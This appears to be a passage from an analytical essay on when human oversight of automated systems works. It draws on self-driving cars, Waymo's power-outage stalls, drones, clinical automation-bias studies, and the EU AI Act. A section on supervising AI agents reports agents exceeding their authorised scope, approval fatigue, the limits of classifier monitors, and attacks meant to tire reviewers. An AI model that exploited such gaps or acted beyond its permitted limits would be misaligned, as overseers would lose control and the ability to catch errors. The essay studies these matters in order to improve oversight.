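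Vasquez's inattention was also fairly predictable. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The investigators call humans "very poor" at watching a machine for failures, especially when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The closest military parallel is the Patriot crews of 2003. The US Army had trained them to trust their software, then relied on them to catch its errors.

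Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. An outside prosecutor reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber, and Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The local office later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a different phone and she was reading work messages, and argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone.

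Vasquez's case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs blame for a system's failure. She had neglected her one task, whereas the drone operator in the minibus example had followed orders. But Uber had decided to rely on her attention after removing most of the safeguards against a lapse. When it resumed testing, it changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

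### Waymo's stalled taxis, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe. These requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the staff fell behind.

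A car that has asked for confirmation waits where it is until somebody answers. Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. (The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be a count of stoppages, since Waymo didn't have that many cars there.) People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of these incidents delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

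The channel for reporting such problems was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). San Francisco told the regulator that the city's records can't provide a comprehensive view, so the full effect on emergency response is unknown.

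A rough calculation suggests that the main problem was many requests arriving at once, rather than the total number. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each answer took a minute and the cars had sent one request for each of the 7,000 signals, 70 agents could have done the 117 hours of work in an hour and 40 minutes. But if all 829 cars had sent requests at the same moment, the last would have waited about 12 minutes, then perhaps sent another at the next dark light. The real numbers are uncertain, because the agents also serve other cities and Waymo declined to tell city officials the ratio of remote operators to cars.

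The calculation for an operator supervising several drones assumed that requests arrive at random times. That assumption failed for Waymo during the power cut, when a single cause led many cars to request help at once. A jammer or a field of decoys could cause a similar surge in requests from a group of drones, so an army that sets staffing levels by the average number of requests will have too few operators during a surge.

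The overload made Waymo's cars wait for a human, though, whereas the fear with drones is that it will make operators rush their approvals. The backlog of cars was visible on the streets, but rushed approvals can look normal in the log. Waiting is also a much better option for a car than for a drone in a dive, although it wasn't always safe for everyone else on 20 December.

Part of Waymo's remedy was to drop the human check. One of its directors told the city that the company can now notify its cars of a regional outage, so that they don't need to ask staff at dark traffic lights (quoted by Wang). This is sensible if the staff nearly always said yes, but it removes a real safeguard if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of a bus. Waymo's published account doesn't give the rate of refusals. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, would require backup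 remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). The two remedies are compatible, since cars that ask less often leave more staff for the hard cases.

Adding remote staff won't help if they give bad advice. Senator Markey's office reports that every company it asked claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

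### When a civilian drone loses its link

Civilian aviation rules address the risk that a drone will lose contact with its pilot. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way of recovering a lost link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the risk to others. The American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, are less specific. They require the pilot to check the control link before take-off and to ensure that the aircraft won't be an undue hazard to people if it gets out of control for any reason.

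Many small drones meet such requirements by climbing to a preset height, flying back to the take-off point and landing. Larger ones that share airspace with crewed aircraft can follow a planned route while their transponder sends 7400, the code reserved for lost links. Air traffic controllers can then keep other aircraft away even though nobody is steering the drone.

The lost-link procedure is the civilian version of limits set before launch, and it depends on the rest of the aircraft working. In April 2006, a pilot flying a Predator B for US Customs and Border Protection switched control from one console to another after the first locked up. He hadn't followed the checklist, and a lever on the second console was in a position that cut off the fuel. The drone began to lose height, and he didn't know why. He deliberately shut down the link, expecting the lost-link procedure to make the drone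 climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until he could regain contact. But the drone had no engine power, so it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

A civilian regulator can require a drone to end its flight safely when it loses the control link, because this usually means only a late parcel or an unfinished survey. If an army followed the same rule, its enemy could protect tanks from drones by jamming the link. Civilian procedures also generally assume that nobody is interfering on purpose, so a drone returning home by satellite navigation could end up in the wrong place if somebody is spoofing the signal.

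### Doctors with misleading advice

Automation bias is easier to test in a hospital than at the front, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about old cases without hurting a patient. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

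| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group, which had only five radiologists, got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists never rated these images without a suggestion, so the study can't show how many errors they would have made alone. A rating one step off also counted as an error, though it doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

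In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. They had 457 American clinicians diagnose patients with breathing failure from chest X-rays and case notes. Accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by about 3 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11 with a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw highlighted areas of the X-ray that supposedly explained the model's answer. The highlighting barely reduced the loss of accuracy, even when the highlighted area had nothing to do with the disease.

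Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, while those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. The study was small and used text instead of images. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

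These doctors are in roughly the position of a drone operator whose screen already shows a label. The West Point cadets, who had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, switched to a wrong answer only about 8% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that people check an AI's advice better once they have formed their own opinion. A radiologist usually has more time than a drone operator and can look at older images or ask a colleague. A suspicious mammogram also leads to further tests that can catch a false alarm before anyone operates, whereas a drone strike has no later check. A missed cancer is harder to catch because a woman told that her image is normal goes home without those tests.

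### Does reliance on AI erode the skill to check it?

A supervisor can only correct a machine if he can still do its job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks possible growths in the bowel on the doctor's screen. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed *without* the software in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

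Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance alone, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

It is much less certain that the software caused the drop. The study was observational, and the workload changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate *with* AI was 25.3%, also below the rate before the software arrived. Loss of skill doesn't readily explain that, because the software was there to help, so something else probably changed as well, such as the mix of patients or the pace of work. Three months also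 seems very quick for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, though they could have got into the habit of waiting for a box to appear.

The Patriot crews whose skills had "atrophied" had mostly been training for something else, but the Polish doctors were still doing the same procedure every week, half the time without the software. If the finding holds up, ordinary practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. That would matter for any army that expects its pilots to take over when terminal guidance fails. A pilot would also need a working link to the drone, while a doctor can always keep watching the screen.

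### When review improves the result

The German breast-screening programme is a more encouraging example. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women, about 261,000 of whom had a radiologist who used AI. The software labelled more than half of the images as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists to look again when they judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious.

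The alert appeared for 3,959 women. After review, the screening teams called 541 of them back for more tests, and 204 had cancer. Recalling every woman the software flagged would have meant about 19 recalls for each of those cancers, compared with fewer than three after human review. The radiologists may have wrongly dismissed some alerts, so the first figure could be a little too high, but the review clearly removed many false alarms. The software clearly helped too, because the first radiologist had passed those 204 cancers as normal.

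Overall, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments missed.

The safety net worked under conditions that drone crews rarely have. Radiologists made their own judgement before seeing the alert, alerts were rare enough (about 15 per 1,000 women) to deserve attention, and the image stayed still. An equivalent second check for drones would be a program that alerts the crew to a person in the picture. It might have helped the Kabul crew, but it would probably be little use to an operator five seconds from impact.

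### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments also use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, benefits or a visit from a social worker, and often promise that a human will make the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials can override it, and some require the human's involvement to be meaningful.

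Green first argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He cites the research on automation bias and experiments in which lay people predicted how criminal defendants would behave. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone, so on average their corrections made the predictions worse. Judges often override scores, but not always for good reasons. A study of bail in Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

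He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed algorithm acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disregard the score, and it required written warnings about the score's limitations. That freedom gives a defendant little protection if judges can't tell when the score is wrong. The promise of oversight also moves responsibility from the agency that bought the algorithm to the official who uses it.

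Green doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. They should then submit this evidence to public review. If they can't show both, he says, they shouldn't use the algorithm. These requirements are stricter than most oversight rules, including the EU's AI Act.

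A newer experiment supports his first step. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A person looking at one application at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern that only shows up across hundreds.

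An army that answers every concern about its drones by saying that a human approves each strike is doing what Green criticises. The civilian and military cases are less alike after the decision has been made. A defendant usually knows that a court has sentenced him and can appeal, and outsiders can often compare thousands of public decisions with the scores used to make them. People under a drone can't appeal, and armies rarely publish the data needed for such a comparison.

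Green's evidence is mostly about average accuracy, but a human who makes a good algorithm slightly worse on ordinary cases might still be worth having if she catches its occasional disasters. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found something close to this. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used an algorithm to score calls to its child-abuse hotline, and a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

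The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them some basis for doubting a score that didn't fit. The study measured whether they followed bad scores, not whether the children were better off as a result. It is still good evidence that human review can work outside a laboratory when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A drone operator is in a similar position after watching a street for ten minutes, but not when shown only the cropped image that the software has marked.

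## Which lessons carry over to the oversight of civilian AI?

The military and civilian cases together support a few general rules about when a human check works, and a hospital example shows what following them would require.

Suppose a company sells software that reads each emergency patient's complaint, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level and suggests one of five levels of urgency. One nurse at a central desk approves or changes the suggestions for several hospitals. At night, 40 patients arrive an hour, so she has 90 seconds for each. On the worst winter evenings, 240 arrive an hour, and she has 15 seconds for each.

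*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* says that a triage nurse normally has three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, so the reviewer works 12 to 20 times as fast. However, *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites studies of ordinary triage in which staff assigned between 14.5% and 33% of patients to the wrong level.

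### Test the check on the worst evening

Oversight should be judged under the worst conditions it is likely to face, because a surge weakens the check just when more depends on it. A company that tests its tool at night could truthfully report that the reviewer has a minute and a half per patient, but that figure would be a poor guide to a January evening with 240 arrivals an hour. Drone operators also tend to lose their link close to the target, and Waymo's remote staff fell behind when the power failed.

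According to the same article on triage nurses, patient numbers grow by 8 to 12% a year. At 10%, the 240 patients on the worst evening would become about 320 after three years, and the 15 seconds for each patient would fall to 11.

Even if hardly any tool passed such a test, patients could still benefit from one on quieter days, because the hospital needn't use the same procedure every day. It could approve the tool for up to 60 patients an hour per reviewer, or one a minute, and call in more staff or return to ordinary triage above that number. "Expected" means something like the peaks of the last five winters, not every imaginable disaster.

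### When approval counts as control

Approval should count as control only if the person giving it has the information to spot a mistake, the time to use it and the power to refuse. Chin and colleagues reach a similar position from general theory. They describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail at any step.

The nurse can compare the complaint with the suggested level in 15 seconds, but she can't see that the patient is grey and sweating. She may also be less able to refuse the suggested level than it appears. If changing it means writing a two-minute justification, eight more patients will arrive before she finishes.

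Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of the 240 patients, or 24, and the hurried nurse catches one error in eight. She corrects three, leaving 21. At the lowest error rate reported for ordinary triage, staff would have assigned the wrong priority to about 35. The hospital may well be right to buy the software, but most of the improvement comes from the software's accuracy. The hospital should therefore ask whether it would accept the software running almost alone, as it does on the worst evening.

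(The totals can also mislead. If the 35 were mostly patients whom staff placed one level too high, and the 21 were mostly missed heart attacks, the software would be worse.)

### Limits, and what happens when nobody answers

Where live supervision may fail, people should set limits in advance, just as a drone crew can restrict the type of target, the area and the time. A hospital that uses AI to assess patients could require a bedside nurse to see infants, patients with chest pain and patients whose oxygen level is below a set value, so that the software never decides about them alone. This limit is easier to enforce than a drone's boundary because the patient's age is in the record and no adversary is feeding false readings to the oxygen monitor.

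The limit takes staff time, though. If 15% of patients meet the rule, 36 an hour need perhaps four minutes each, or 144 minutes of nursing every hour. A hospital that can't find two or three extra nurses on the worst evening can't enforce the limit.

The designers also have to choose what happens if the 15 seconds run out. If the suggestion takes effect automatically, an overloaded reviewer will let suggestions through unchecked and nobody will notice. If the patient has to wait for a review, the overload is visible, but a patient with sepsis may die waiting. The stalled Waymo that delayed an ambulance also showed that stopping is not always safe.

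A better default would apply the software's urgent ratings at once but require a person to confirm any suggestion that a patient can wait. If nobody confirmed it within a set time, a nurse would go to the waiting room. This works only while the software rates a modest share of patients as urgent, so the hospital would also have to monitor that share.

### Records and blame

Suppose a man with back pain dies of a torn aorta in the waiting room. The log shows that the software suggested low urgency and that the nurse approved the suggestion after 11 seconds. An inquiry with only this log would probably blame the nurse.

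Other people made choices that mattered more than the nurse's. A manager put one nurse in charge of several hospitals, a committee left back pain off the list of exceptions, and an engineer set the score at which the software flags a patient as urgent. The hospital should record who made each of these decisions, when and why, along with the software version and how long each case was on the screen. An army could do the same for the limits it sets on a drone.

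According to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, nurses who use AI triage have to accept or override its output and "remain accountable for the final triage decision". It is reasonable to hold nurses accountable if they have examined the patient, but unfair if they had only 11 seconds and a line of text to judge by.

Reviewers can still be blamed under this rule, depending on what they could have known and done. If the record had said "tearing pain, collapsed at home" and the nurse had had 90 seconds on a quiet night, she would share the fault. This addresses a concern a hospital manager might raise, that reviewers who are never blamed will stop paying attention. The Uber operator in Tempe shows that inattention is a real problem.

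### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission gives the example of software that prioritises emergency-department patients. *Article 14* of the Act sets out the requirements for human oversight of such systems, which fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop them. *Article 26* covers deployers, such as hospitals.

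| Rule from the cases | Closest duty in the Act | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge oversight on the worst expected day | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use | Whether a test on a quiet day is enough |
| Count approval only with information, time and power to refuse | Reviewers can understand, disregard and override the output; deployers choose people with competence, training, authority and support | How much time a decision needs |
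| Fix limits in advance | Providers build in safeguards or specify them for the deployer, in proportion to the risk | Which limits |
| Choose a safe default | A stop button or similar procedure halts the system "in a safe state" | What happens if nobody presses it |
| Log who set which limit | Deployers keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Who chose the thresholds and the staffing |
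| Don't load blame on the last human | The duties fall on providers and deployers | How a hospital treats its own staff |

The most important omission is time. A lawyer could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a triage tool in 15 seconds per patient, or that the "necessary support" a deployer owes its reviewers includes enough colleagues to share the work. Both readings seem right, but neither article mentions workload or sets a numerical requirement.

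Article 14 names automation bias and says reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since wrong advice misled even doctors with AI training. Making reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer, as the West Point cadets did, would probably help more, though it takes time that the nurse doesn't have.

Companies may also follow the wording of an oversight rule without providing meaningful oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart can identify the nurse responsible for a decision without showing whether she has time to make it.

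The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each of them would miss 70% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 49%. In practice, two people looking at the same photograph and score will often make the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. The Act lets governments drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there can deprive someone of their freedom.

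None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Emergency triage is a listed use, but some triage systems may also be medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, so either date might apply. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says medical devices that need an outside assessment remain high-risk under the amendment.

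The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), so it does not cover a drone that only armies use. If an army ran the triage tool in a field hospital, the exclusion would presumably cover that use, but a civilian hospital using the same tool would have to comply with the Act. The boundary is less clear for national security, which is difficult to separate from public security in practice, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers.

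### One supervisor, many agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. In 2026 some agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, so their supervisors have real mistakes to catch. The European Commission says that the existing definitions in the EU AI Act cover agents. Whether Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement, applies depends on the use. It would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but usually not one that writes software.

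A common safeguard is to pause an agent before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that the safeguard failed. The company also ran an experiment in which an outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

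An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so using both checks on every command would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and a programmer protecting hers might be more careful. The company's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model did the grading, and users had chosen which mode to work in, so differences between users may explain part of the gap. But even if the catch rate of 5% after 50 requests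 tripled, manual approval would still be a poor safeguard.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that responding to a missed error by sending the supervisor more actions to check can make things less safe, because every request uses up attention. Suppose twenty agents each take 30 actions an hour, and six of the 600 actions are dangerous. A supervisor who looks at all of them has six seconds for each. If she catches 5% of the dangerous ones, she stops about one every three hours. If software instead picks out the 30 riskiest actions, she has two minutes for each. If five of the six dangerous actions are among them and she catches 60%, she stops three an hour.

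The second arrangement depends on the software that picks the 30, because nobody looks at the other 570. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating attention, with rules for when an agent must stop and ask. Those rules are limits fixed in advance, and somebody should have to sign them. They should also sit outside the agent, in a separate program or in the permissions of its account, because an agent that has already exceeded its limits can't be relied on to enforce them.

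People seem to judge better when they make larger, earlier decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every action.

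Irreversible actions need the strictest limits, since a stop button is no use after an agent has published a secret or wired money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail for this reason. For most other work, the safe default is to pause. Claude Code instead goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Asking the user did badly in the experiment, but it may still be sensible here, because a request that follows several blocks is rare and signals trouble, unlike the fiftieth routine request.

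*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to describe agents acting faster than people can review them, and notes that this can last a long time before any visible failure. The problem can also get worse as people keep using AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use wears down the skills that oversight needs, and they want employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their expertise. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still thin, as the Polish colonoscopy study showed, but rotation costs little and would also help with tiredness.

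### Why war may be a poor guide

Some people would reject the comparison between military and civilian AI. The drafters of the AI Act kept the two apart, and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* calls public international law the "more appropriate" framework for military AI. Mitchell and colleagues trace one root of the phrase "human in the loop" to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises a consequential action. Applying that model to civilian AI may have narrowed the debate to whether a person approves or rejects an action at the last moment, but a hospital can also redesign the tool, decide not to buy it or hire more nurses.

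Most of the rules above could be supported without the drone cases, by evidence from test cars and radiologists and by Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of how automation erodes the skills of the people who have to step in when it fails. The drone cases are most useful for the situation where supervision stops entirely, which designers of civilian systems can too easily leave out of their plans.

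The ethics carries over much less well than the engineering. A commander may lawfully kill enemy soldiers and may accept some civilian deaths if the expected military advantage is great enough. A hospital has to make some patients wait, but all of them have a claim to its care, and it can't justify a death in the waiting room by an advantage elsewhere. An army's tolerance of an error rate therefore doesn't justify the same rate in a hospital.

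In war, an opponent also attacks the link on purpose. When the triage desk loses contact, a crashed server is a more likely cause, and a backup connection may solve the problem. AI agents are closer to the military case. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

A more important difference is that civilian systems can often slow down or stop. Armies set limits before launch because a jammer may cut the link whatever they do, whereas the nurse has 15 seconds because somebody decided to employ only one nurse. A company that says nobody could supervise its system live may only mean that supervision would be expensive. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that oversight can undermine the commercial case for an autonomous agent. A civilian deployer should therefore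 have to show that it can't slow the system or hire more people before it relies on preset limits alone.

Finally, people affected by a civilian system may be able to challenge it. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from the Annex III list helps make decisions about them. European data protection law also protects them against "solely automated" decisions, which *When Is a Decision Automated?* examines. This gives deployers a bad reason to add a person who approves everything, since the decisions might then no longer seem solely automated.

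An appeal months later won't help a patient with a torn aorta. But unlike people under a drone, he can tell someone at the desk that his pain is getting worse, and the hospital can make sure that person has the time and authority to move him up the queue.
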